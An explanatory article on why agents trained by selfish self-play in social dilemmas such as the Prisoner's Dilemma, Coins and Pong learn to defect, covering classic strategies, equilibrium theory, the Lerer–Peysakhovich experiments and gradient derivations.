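# Self-play reinforcement learning in social dilemmas: why it learns to defect and misses the gains of cooperation

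## What are social dilemmas, self-play and conditional cooperation?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Rival firms face one when they set prices, as do rival states when they decide how much to spend on arms. Self-play trains a computer program by having it play against copies of itself, and the strongest programs for Go and chess were trained this way. In social dilemmas, however, agents that learn by self-play, each for its own reward, usually end up defecting. They earn far less than they could with a partner who rewards cooperation and punishes defection. The reasons lie partly in game theory and partly in how a learning program treats the other player.

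### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists. In it, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and tempts each to confess, and neither knows what the other will do. Staying silent counts as cooperation and confessing as defection.

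The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 standard. Many researchers prefer the donation game, a version with only two quantities. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses this form.

| Moves (first player, second player) | Payoffs with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs in cost-and-benefit form |
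|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | b − c, b − c |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | −c, b |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | b, −c |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defection earns more than cooperation whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given, fixed partner. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

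The two versions are slightly different games. In the cost-and-benefit form, defecting saves c against any partner. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no choice of b and c reproduces those payoffs. This difference changes how patient a player must be for cooperation to be worthwhile.

### Repetition and the classic strategies

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base their move on what the other did before. But if they know which round is last, both defect in it, because no later round can be affected. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually study games with no known end, using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a point earned next round is worth δ points now. One can also read δ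 as the probability that the game continues for another round.

A policy for the repeated game specifies a first move and a reply to each history. The simplest policies depend only on the previous round. Below, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | First move | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and its partner defected | After it defected and its partner cooperated | After both defected |
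|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | C | C | C | C | C |
| Pure defector | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | C |
| Generous TFT | C | C | C with probability g, else D | C | C with probability g, else D |

The last four are conditional cooperators, which cooperate as long as the partner does and stop when cheated. People often behave this way too. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that people in repeated interactions tend to react to whether others cooperate.

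These strategies differ in how they recover from a defection. Tit-for-tat (TFT) copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. It is also called win-stay, lose-shift because this rule amounts to repeating a move that went well and switching after one that went badly.

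If one of two identical players defects by accident, what happens next depends on their strategy. Two grim trigger players never return to mutual cooperation. Two TFT players take turns defecting, and if accidents keep happening, however rarely, their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25 a round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. Two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. But against a player that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every second round and averages half a point, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1.

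Generous TFT ends TFT's cycles of retaliation by forgiving a fraction g of defections. Too much forgiveness makes defection more profitable than cooperation, so the usual formula sets g at the highest value that avoids this, which is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Here T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being the lone cooperator (0). For a player who does not discount the future, alternating between defection and cooperation is as profitable as steady cooperation when g equals the first value, and constant defection is as profitable when g equals the second. With these payoffs the values are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same formula but prints 25%, apparently by mistake. In the cost-and-benefit form, both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b.

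Wolfe and Plotkin write such strategies as two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The pure cooperator is (1, 1), the pure defector (0, 0), TFT (1, 0) and generous TFT (1, g). The difference between the two numbers is the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for TFT and 0 for the pure cooperator and pure defector, which act the same whatever their partner did. Pavlov can't be written this way because its next move also depends on its own last move.

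TFT became famous by winning two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played one another over many rounds. Its rivals' designers in the second tournament had seen the results of the first. In the most faithful re-run, about twenty years later, TFT came fourteenth out of fifty. No strategy is best against every set of opponents. For example, constant defection earns the most against partners who ignore history.

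### How much the future must count

Take a partner who plays grim trigger, with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Cooperating for ever brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

TFT deters defection less, because a player who defects can restore cooperation by accepting one round of punishment. The player earns 5 by defecting, gets 0 by cooperating while TFT punishes it, and can then defect for 5 again. This alternation earns 5 every other round, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Since TFT remembers only the last move, it is enough to compare steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation. Steady cooperation does at least as well as steady defection when δ ≥ 1/2, as before, but it does at least as well as alternation only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥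 2/3. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, steady defection 6.5, and alternation about 7.8.

Against Pavlov, constant defection yields 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the same as cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first, so a player who discounts the future at all prefers to defect. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) give the general threshold for the discount factor, (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 with these payoffs. For the cost-and-benefit form of the game, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive thresholds of c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for Pavlov in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*.

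| Partner's strategy | Discount factor needed with 5, 3, 1, 0 | In cost-and-benefit form |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/2 | c/b |
| TFT | 2/3 | c/b |
| Pavlov | 1 (never reached) | c/(b − c) |

With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, the thresholds are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Whether Pavlov can sustain cooperation at all therefore depends on the payoffs a researcher chooses.

### Many equilibria, and the status of tit-for-tat

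If both players use grim trigger and are patient enough, neither can gain by deviating, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a player who cooperates against a constant defector only lowers its own payoff. The folk theorem holds that, with sufficiently patient players, almost any pattern of payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone, which here means more than 1 a round. Players sustain the pattern by threatening to withdraw cooperation if the other departs from it. They might cooperate in every round in one equilibrium and in a third of rounds in another. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches, so that depends on how they learn.

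Two TFT players are also in Nash equilibrium, provided δ is at least 2/3 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that they are not, because the best response to TFT is to cooperate always. Always cooperating is a best response, but so is TFT, since both cooperate in every round against a TFT partner and earn the same. Neither player can gain by switching strategy, which is all a Nash equilibrium requires. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, prove more generally that, in cost-and-benefit games without discounting, some unconditional policy is always a best response to a strategy that looks only at its partner's last move. If that strategy is an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate, any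 partner who keeps cooperating does equally well, whatever rule produces the cooperation.

Two TFT players generally fail a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires their strategies to remain best responses after every possible history, including those neither player intended. Suppose δ = 0.9 and one player defects by accident. If the other retaliates, as TFT prescribes, its payoffs alternate 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3. If it ignores the defection, both return to steady cooperation, worth 30. In general, players who value future payoffs enough for TFT to deter them from defecting also do better by ignoring an accidental defection than by punishing it.

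A TFT pair is subgame perfect only when the payoffs and discount factor satisfy exact equations, which *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) derives. The equations have no solution for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, and in the cost-and-benefit form they hold only when δ equals c/b. The paper also proves that if one player uses a deterministic policy that depends only on the partner's past moves, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the discount factor is defection by both players in every round. This result does not apply to grim trigger and Pavlov because they also depend on the player's own past moves.

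The stricter test matters for learning programs because they try random moves as they train, and so often reach histories that perfect play would avoid. When Geng and colleagues state that TFT is not an equilibrium, they mean that it fails a test of this kind, which requires every prescribed move to be strictly the best one after every observation.

### How a program learns to play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number as its reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more discounted reward over time.

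Q-learning does this by keeping a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. After every move the agent shifts the relevant entry a little towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in that situation, and α is a small step size. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory, there are four situations and two moves, so the agent learns only eight estimates. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks at random to keep testing the alternative.

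Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table. The policy might consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The agent uses games it has played to estimate how its expected reward would change if each probability rose slightly, then moves all four a small step in the direction that raises reward. Each update considers only small changes to the current policy.

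Environments too complex for a payoff table can be described as Markov games. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the chance of each next state after the players have acted, and a reward for each player. Lerer and Peysakhovich use one called Coins, in which two players move about a 5 × 5 board. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2 points. Cooperating or defecting in Coins involves a series of actions, and Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' rewards. The state must also include some record of past behaviour, because an agent that sees only the current board can't tell whether its partner has just taken a coin of the agent's colour, so it can't reward or punish the partner's behaviour.

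### Three practices that share the name self-play

In the most literal form of self-play, one policy plays both sides. Bertrand and colleagues use a single Q-table to choose both players' moves, with each player viewing the last round from its own side. Whatever the agent learns, its partner learns at the same time, so the agent never plays against a partner more forgiving or more vengeful than itself. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls training against only the latest version of the agent "naive self-play".

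Researchers also use the term self-play when two separate learners of the same kind train together. Each has its own policy, and the two policies may come to differ. The learners can update at the same time or take turns, one keeping its policy fixed while the other adapts to it, as in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

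A third practice stores earlier versions of the agent and draws training partners from them. This guards against a common failure in which an agent tuned to its latest partner forgets how to handle older ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner trained only against its newest copy can cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors, whereas one trained against the whole collection is pushed towards mixing all three. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the video game StarCraft II, links this kind of training to fictitious self-play, a procedure that approximates a Nash equilibrium by having each player learn a best response to its partner's past behaviour.

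All three practices leave open what reward the agents receive. In selfish self-play, each agent maximises its own reward and treats its partner as part of the environment. In joint-reward training, each agent receives the sum of both players' rewards, which removes the incentive to cheat during training. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this is equivalent to a single agent controlling both players, so the usual guarantees that learning will converge apply. Selfish self-play has no such guarantee in general. If it does converge and the learning has been accurate, the two policies are best responses to each other, which makes them an equilibrium, though possibly a bad one.

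### Why self-play is safe in Go and not here

Self-play became known through two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists Go, chess and shogi among its successes. In such games, a policy that belongs to an equilibrium is safe against any opponent. Suppose two policies are in equilibrium and the first player's expected payoff is v. The second player's policy is a best response to the first's, so it maximizes the second player's expected payoff. Because the game is zero-sum, it also minimizes the first player's. Any other opponent must therefore leave the first player with an expected payoff of at least v. All equilibria of such a game share the same v, so an agent that reaches any of them through self-play has this guarantee even against opponents it has never met.

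In a social dilemma, a partner who maximizes its own payoff need not minimize the agent's, and a partner who departs from the equilibrium may lower both their payoffs. Two patient grim-trigger players earn 3 a round together, but a grim-trigger player paired with a pure defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two Pavlov players are in equilibrium when δ exceeds 1/2. Against a pure defector, however, Pavlov loses an average of half a point a round, while always defecting would have earned it zero.

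A player who always defects gets at least 1 a round against any partner. But that guaranteed payoff is low, and it now matters a great deal which equilibrium training reaches. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a tit-for-tat (TFT) partner, constant defection earns a discounted total of 14, while steady cooperation earns 30.

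## How does a self-play agent fare against cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators?

The comparison of constant defection with steady cooperation against TFT used policies specified in advance. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a similar comparison with policies that agents had learned. Their paper, first posted in July 2017 and revised in 2018, is the original source of the finding that agents trained by selfish self-play do very well against pure cooperators and badly against each other. Against a conditional cooperator, these agents earn about half of what they could have earned.

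### The games and the training

Lerer and Peysakhovich used two games. In Coins, the board game described above, a player who takes a coin of the partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so their combined reward falls by 1. Cooperators collect only coins of their own colour.

The other game, the Pong Player's Dilemma, changes the rewards of the Atari video game Pong. A player who scores gets 1 point and the partner loses 2, which lowers their combined total by 1. The pair does best when neither player scores, and cooperators learn to hit the ball gently back and forth.

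In each game, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents by selfish self-play and others on the sum of both players' rewards. They repeated the training 100 times in Coins and 18 times in Pong so the results wouldn't depend on a single run. Joint-reward training produced pure cooperators, while selfish self-play produced pure defectors that grabbed every coin they could reach and tried to win every point.

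They also entered a conditional cooperator, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), built from one cooperative policy and one defecting policy. It plays the cooperative policy until its partner has gained too much by deviating, plays the defecting policy long enough to cancel that gain, and then cooperates again. Each pairing of agent types played 1,000 matches.

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), a follow-up by the same two researchers, reused the 18 Pong pairs. It describes networks that receive only the current screen and how it differs from the previous frame. An agent with no longer memory than that can't remember who scored a minute ago, so it can't learn to punish a partner for defecting or to avoid punishment itself. The tournament therefore measures what defection earns against different partners,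 but it doesn't show whether a self-play agent with a longer memory would also have defected.

### What the Coins agents earned

The table gives the average reward per match of the agent named in each row.

| Agent | Against a pure cooperator | Against a pure defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A pure cooperator earned 65 against amTFT.

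The defector does by far the best against the pure cooperator, which never takes the defector's coins and never retaliates. The defector earns 109 points, 40 more than amTFT earns against the same partner. If every partner were a pure cooperator, selfish self-play would have produced an excellent policy.

Two defectors earn 2 points each. Their rewards are close to zero because each agent gains a point for every coin it picks up but loses about as many points in total when its partner takes coins of its colour. A pair's combined reward equals the number of coins the two collect minus twice the number that go to the wrong player, so a combined reward of 4 means that almost half the coins went to the wrong player, as one would expect if both agents ignored colour.

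Against amTFT, the defector earns 32 points, about half the 65 a cooperator would earn. This is the experiment's most important result because amTFT would have cooperated if its partner had, so the defector lost most of the gains from cooperation by defecting.

The defector's 32 points are still far more than the 2 it earns against another defector. If amTFT switched to defection for good after the first offence, as grim trigger does, the defector would end up with close to 2. But amTFT keeps returning to cooperation, and each time it does, the defector can exploit it again. A score of 32 is roughly what a defector would earn if it spent 28% of the match facing a pure cooperator and the rest facing another defector. Forgiving also lowers amTFT's own score, which averages −14 in these matches, 16 points worse than if it had defected throughout.

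The defector also beats amTFT head to head, by 32 to −14. But the game isn't zero-sum, so this result doesn't settle which agent is better. Two amTFT agents playing each other earn 63 each, almost twice the defector's score against amTFT.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a learning rule called DUOS against eight other methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. DUOS lost six of its eight head-to-head matchups but had the highest average score. They point out that a player who wins by 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than one who draws 3 to 3.

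Lee and colleagues also entered naive learners, which treat the partner's policy as fixed while improving their own. Scores were scaled so that the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1. When two naive learners played each other, they scored 0.031 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.900 in the Coin Game (also called Coins). We can infer little from the 0.900 about how much they cooperated, because the scale only compares entrants with one another. DUOS, the top scorer in the Coin Game, had learned a rule for it that was almost the same as ordinary policy gradient learning. An M-FOS variant whose training included self-play scored 1.248 outside the tournament.

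### Three measures of a good strategy

Since winning matches is the wrong goal, Lerer and Peysakhovich defined three metrics to compare strategies. S₁(X, Y) is the first player's average reward when it uses strategy X and its partner uses Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's. C is the trained cooperative policy and D is the trained defecting one.

- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X). This is what the strategy earns against a copy of itself.
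- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D). This compares the strategy's reward against a defector with what defection would have earned there. A negative number means that the defector exploits it.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D). This is how much a partner gains by cooperating with the strategy instead of defecting on it.

The simple strategies from the Prisoner's Dilemma show how the metrics work. The results below are averages over a very long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

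| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Pure defector | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| TFT | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Pavlov | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

The pure cooperator does well with itself, but it's easy to exploit and rewards its partner for defecting. The pure defector is safe by definition but gets little when it plays itself. Tit-for-tat (TFT) does well with itself, is hard to exploit and doesn't reward its partner for defecting.

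In Coins, amTFT has a SelfMatch of 63, compared with 2 for the defector. Its Safety is −14 − 2 = −16, and its IncentC is 65 − 32 = 33. It is less safe than ordinary TFT because it keeps trying to cooperate with a partner that always defects, but it gives its partner a strong reason to cooperate. A pure cooperator gives its partner a reason to defect, with an IncentC of roughly −40 if two pure cooperators earn about what amTFT and a pure cooperator earn together.

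IncentC compares only full cooperation with full defection, and a partner might do better with something in between. For example, TFT with a discount factor of 0.6 passes the test even though its partner does best by alternating between the two. Safety measures losses only to a selfish defector, not to a partner who would accept losses of its own to do damage. A good score on all three metrics therefore doesn't prove that cooperation is the partner's best response.

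### The Pong results

Lerer and Peysakhovich's Pong figures are less reliable than their Coins figures. Their summary table gives amTFT an IncentC of 2.5, but the payoffs in the appendix yield about 0. The captions on the appendix's two payoff tables also seem to be swapped. Every point in Pong lowers the players' combined reward, so two agents can't both finish with positive averages, and the table in which two amTFT agents earn 63 each must be for Coins. The argument here therefore relies on the Coins results.

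In the follow-up, Peysakhovich and Lerer ran a new tournament with the same 18 trained pairs, which provides a partial check. They added another conditional cooperator, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), which uses only its own accumulated reward to decide what to do and cooperates as long as that reward stays above a threshold.

| Strategy in Pong | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
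| Pure cooperator | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pure defector | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |

Unlike the earlier numbers, these metrics imply consistent payoffs. Two pure cooperators get 0 each. Defecting against a pure cooperator earns 12.3 more than cooperating with it, so the defector gets 12.3. Two defectors lose 5.9 each. A pure cooperator does 18.4 worse than that against a defector, so it gets −24.3. This is almost exactly minus twice the defector's 12.3, as the rules imply if the defector scores nearly every point.

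As in Coins, the defector profits from the pure cooperator and does badly against itself. Two cooperators would have lost no points. With amTFT, a partner gains 2.6 points by cooperating. This incentive is smaller than in Coins but still positive, and it makes the 2.5 in the original summary more believable than the 0.

Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the game so that defection was harder to detect. In this risky version, a player who concedes a point has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, so they kept the same trained cooperators and defectors. In games of 1,000 time steps, amTFT's IncentC barely changed, at 2.5. CCC's fell from 3.3 to −5.7, meaning that a partner now scored more by defecting against it than by cooperating, and its Safety dropped from −4.6 to −12.2.

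Both amTFT and CCC are conditional cooperators that would eventually punish a defector, but amTFT judges its partner's actions by their expected consequences, while CCC responds only after losses push its total score below a threshold. When the losses are rare and large, a defector can score many points before CCC responds, and a short game may end first. How much a defector loses therefore also depends on how quickly its partner detects the defection.

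Fishery, a third game from the follow-up, supports the first half of the finding. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if an agent lets them swim across to its partner, they mature and are worth 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs under each reward scheme. The selfish agents tried to catch every fish, while the joint-reward agents learned to let the young ones go.

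### How the best policy depends on the population

Whether the Coins defector is a good agent depends on which partners it will meet. Suppose that a fraction f of the partners are pure cooperators, a fraction g are pure defectors, and a fraction h are conditional cooperators of the amTFT type, with f + g + h = 1. If an agent meets partners at random, the table of Coins payoffs gives its average reward:

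Defector: 109f + 2g + 32h

amTFT: 69f − 14g + 63h

Subtracting one from the other shows that amTFT earns more only when

31h > 40f + 16g.

Each coefficient is the difference in points between the two policies against one type of partner. Defection scores 40 points more than amTFT against a pure cooperator and 16 more against a defector, while amTFT scores 31 more than defection against a partner that also plays amTFT.

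| Pure cooperators | Pure defectors | amTFT partners | Defector earns | amTFT earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 47.7 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 70.5 | 66.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 36.7 | 55.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 2.0 | −14.0 |

In an even three-way mix, defection wins by 47.7 to 39.3, even though a third of the partners punish it. The second and third rows show that when half the partners are amTFT agents, defection wins if the other half are pure cooperators and loses if they are defectors. Defection therefore gains more of an advantage from pure cooperators than from defectors. To come out ahead, amTFT needs to make up more than 56% of the population if the rest are pure cooperators, but 34% is enough if the rest are defectors.

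The last row resembles selfish self-play after both copies have learned to defect. The agent's only partner is then another defector, against which defection scores 16 points more than amTFT. This comparison leaves out the 31 points that amTFT would gain in a population of conditional cooperators, because the agent never trains with one.

The calculation assumes a fixed mix of types. Evolutionary game theorists often let the mix change using replicator dynamics, in which types that earn more than average become more common. In a population of only defectors and amTFT agents, the 34% mark then becomes a tipping point, above which amTFT takes over and below which defection does.

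Even if amTFT took over the whole population, it might not last. A pure cooperator among amTFT agents would earn 65 to their 63. This small gap might be chance, or it could arise because amTFT agents occasionally punish each other by mistake. If pure cooperators did spread past 44% of the population, defectors would again earn more than amTFT agents.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies replicator dynamics to programs that language models wrote for the Coin Game. From every starting mix, payoff-maximising programs took over the whole population, and the cooperative and deceptive types died out. The result doesn't test the thresholds above, because amTFT was not among the types and the programs could read each other's code in advance. It does show that cooperative programs can die out even with that access.

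## Why does each learning step favour defection?

In Coins, agents trained by selfish self-play earned almost nothing against one another, although every update was meant to raise the agent's own reward. Wolfe and Plotkin derive the effect of such an update in the simpler donation game, with cost c and benefit b. They consider strategies (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The degree of reciprocity r is p − q.

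### What one more act of cooperation returns

Suppose the two players meet for a very long time and don't discount the future. Call the agent player 1 and its partner player 2, and let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of rounds in which they cooperate. The agent's average payoff per round is

b x₂ − c x₁.

The agent sets x₁ through its own strategy, but it also influences x₂, because the partner reacts to what it does. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and this probability is higher by r₂ after a cooperation. Over a long game, then,

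x₂ = q₂ + r₂ x₁.

Substituting this into the payoff gives

b q₂ + (b r₂ − c) x₁.

The agent can't change the first term. In the second, each extra unit of cooperation costs the agent c and makes the partner cooperate r₂ more, which returns b r₂. Cooperating more therefore pays only if

r₂ > c/b.

From here on, b = 1 and c = 0.5 unless stated otherwise. With these values, the partner's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after the learner cooperates than after it defects.

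The partner's reply comes one round later, so if the players discount the future, it is worth δ times as much and the condition becomes δ r₂ > c/b. Tit-for-tat (TFT) has r = 1, which gives δ > c/b, the threshold given earlier. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't allow such a simple rule, because the gain from defecting then depends on the partner's move.

The agent's payoff is linear in x₁, so its best response to a given partner is to cooperate either as much as possible or not at all. Evolutionary theorists divide strategies in the same way. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) places a strategy in the "cooperation rewarding zone" if a single newcomer among players using it does best by cooperating in every round, and in the defection rewarding zone if the newcomer does best by always defecting. Equalizer strategies lie on the border between the zones, and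 every reply to them earns the same payoff.

An agent that could calculate its best response and adopt it at once would also defect against the same partners, so the defection isn't caused by learning in small steps.

A policy gradient learner adjusts p₁ and q₁ rather than x₁ itself. Its expected payoff changes at these rates:

- when p₁ rises: (b r₂ − c) × x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)
- when q₁ rises: (b r₂ − c) × (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

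The factor x₂ appears in the first line because p₁ only matters in rounds after the partner cooperates, and 1 − x₂ appears in the second because q₁ only matters after the partner defects. Dividing by 1 − r₁r₂ accounts for the later effects of an extra cooperation, which changes the partner's next move, then the agent's move after that, and so on. These factors are never negative, so the sign depends only on b r₂ − c. The partner's degree of reciprocity therefore determines whether the agent learns to cooperate or to defect, while the agent's own strategy affects how fast it learns.

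### What different partners teach

The table applies these formulas to a learner that starts by cooperating half the time whatever its partner does, so p = q = 0.5.

| Partner | Partner's (p, q) | r | Effect of raising p | Effect of raising q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pure defector | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Coin-tosser | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
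| Generous TFT | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reverse TFT | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

A learner moves towards defection against both pure cooperators and pure defectors, since neither reacts to what it does, but each changes a different part of its strategy. A pure cooperator never defects, so the learner gets no practice in responding to defection and learns only to stop returning cooperation. Against a pure defector, it learns to stop forgiving, while its willingness to return cooperation, p, barely changes. When Wolfe and Plotkin let players err once in a thousand moves, a learner among pure defectors lost its willingness to forgive 999 times as fast as its willingness to return cooperation.

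Generous TFT is exactly at the threshold. It forgives half of all defections, so a partner that always defects receives b half the time, or 0.5 a round on average. A partner that always cooperates receives b and loses c every round, which also leaves 0.5. Any mix of the two earns the same, so a selfish learner has no incentive to cooperate more or less. Generous TFT is an excellent partner for an agent that already cooperates, but a selfish learner that doesn't yet cooperate would not learn to do so from it.

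Even a pure defector learns to cooperate when it plays against TFT. For a learner at (0, 0), raising q has an effect of +0.5, because cooperating unprompted makes TFT cooperate in the next round. Raising p has no effect at first, because a pure defector gives TFT no cooperation to return. The learner therefore starts by becoming more forgiving.

Few strategies are reciprocal enough to do this. If p and q are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the partner passes the threshold only when p exceeds q by more than 0.5. On a square with p along one side and q along the other, these strategies fill a triangle in the corner around TFT. Its two short sides have length 0.5, so it covers one eighth of the square. For other values of b and c, the share is (1 − c/b)²/2. This stays below one half however small c is, because half of all random strategies cooperate less often after cooperation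 than after defection.

If a learner faced many random partners, the effect of the helpful ones would be combined with that of the rest. Wolfe and Plotkin average the gradient over all of these partners and find that both components are negative, which favours defection, for every strategy the learner could have. The push towards defection is weakest, at about −0.16, for a learner that already plays TFT, but even this learner would start to learn to cooperate less.

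### The effect that self-play leaves out

In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent. If both cooperate with probability 0.5 in every round, each earns an average of 0.25 per round. If the agent then raises its p from 0.5 to 0.6, it cooperates in 55% of rounds instead of 50%. Its partner still cooperates in 50%, because the partner's choices don't depend on what the agent does. The agent's payoff therefore falls to 0.225. This is a drop of 0.025 for an increase of 0.1 in p, which matches the gradient of −0.25 in the table.

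But the copy will change too. If both raise p to 0.6, both cooperate in about 56% of rounds and each earns 0.278, more than before. When both change p together, the payoff changes at a rate of +0.25, the same size as the agent's own gradient but with the opposite sign.

| Who raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Only the partner | 0.300 |
| Both | 0.278 |
| Neither | 0.250 |
| Only the agent | 0.225 |

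These four payoffs have the same order as those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the partner does, the agent earns more by leaving p unchanged, yet both earn more if both raise it than if neither does. The players face a second social dilemma, in which they choose how to change their strategies instead of which move to play.

The difference between −0.25 and +0.25 is the effect of the partner's change on the agent, which is +0.5. A standard policy gradient update leaves this effect out because it estimates how the agent's reward would change if the agent altered its policy and the partner didn't. This is true even when one network plays both sides and learns from both seats' experience, because the update credits each seat only with the rewards that followed from its own moves. The update then lowers p for both players at once, and both earn less than before, although it should have improved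 their payoffs.

The algorithm could avoid this mistake by testing a slightly changed policy against a copy with the same change. It would then measure the +0.25 and move towards cooperation.

Joint-reward training gives the same figure through a different calculation. When the agent raises p, the partner gains at a rate of 0.5 and the agent loses at a rate of 0.25, so their joint reward rises at a rate of 0.25. But the calculation for q is identical, so joint-reward training encourages forgiveness just as strongly and gives the agents no reason to punish. This is consistent with the results in Coins and Pong, where joint-reward training produced pure cooperators.

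### Why neither player becomes a good teacher

An agent with a high degree of reciprocity gives its partner a reason to cooperate, but most of the benefit comes only after the partner has learned to do so. Suppose the partner currently tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. Against it, constant defection earns the agent 0.5 a round, while TFT earns only 0.25. If the agent keeps playing TFT, though, a learning partner will learn to cooperate in every round, and the agent will earn 0.5. If the agent keeps defecting, the partner will stop cooperating and the agent will earn nothing.

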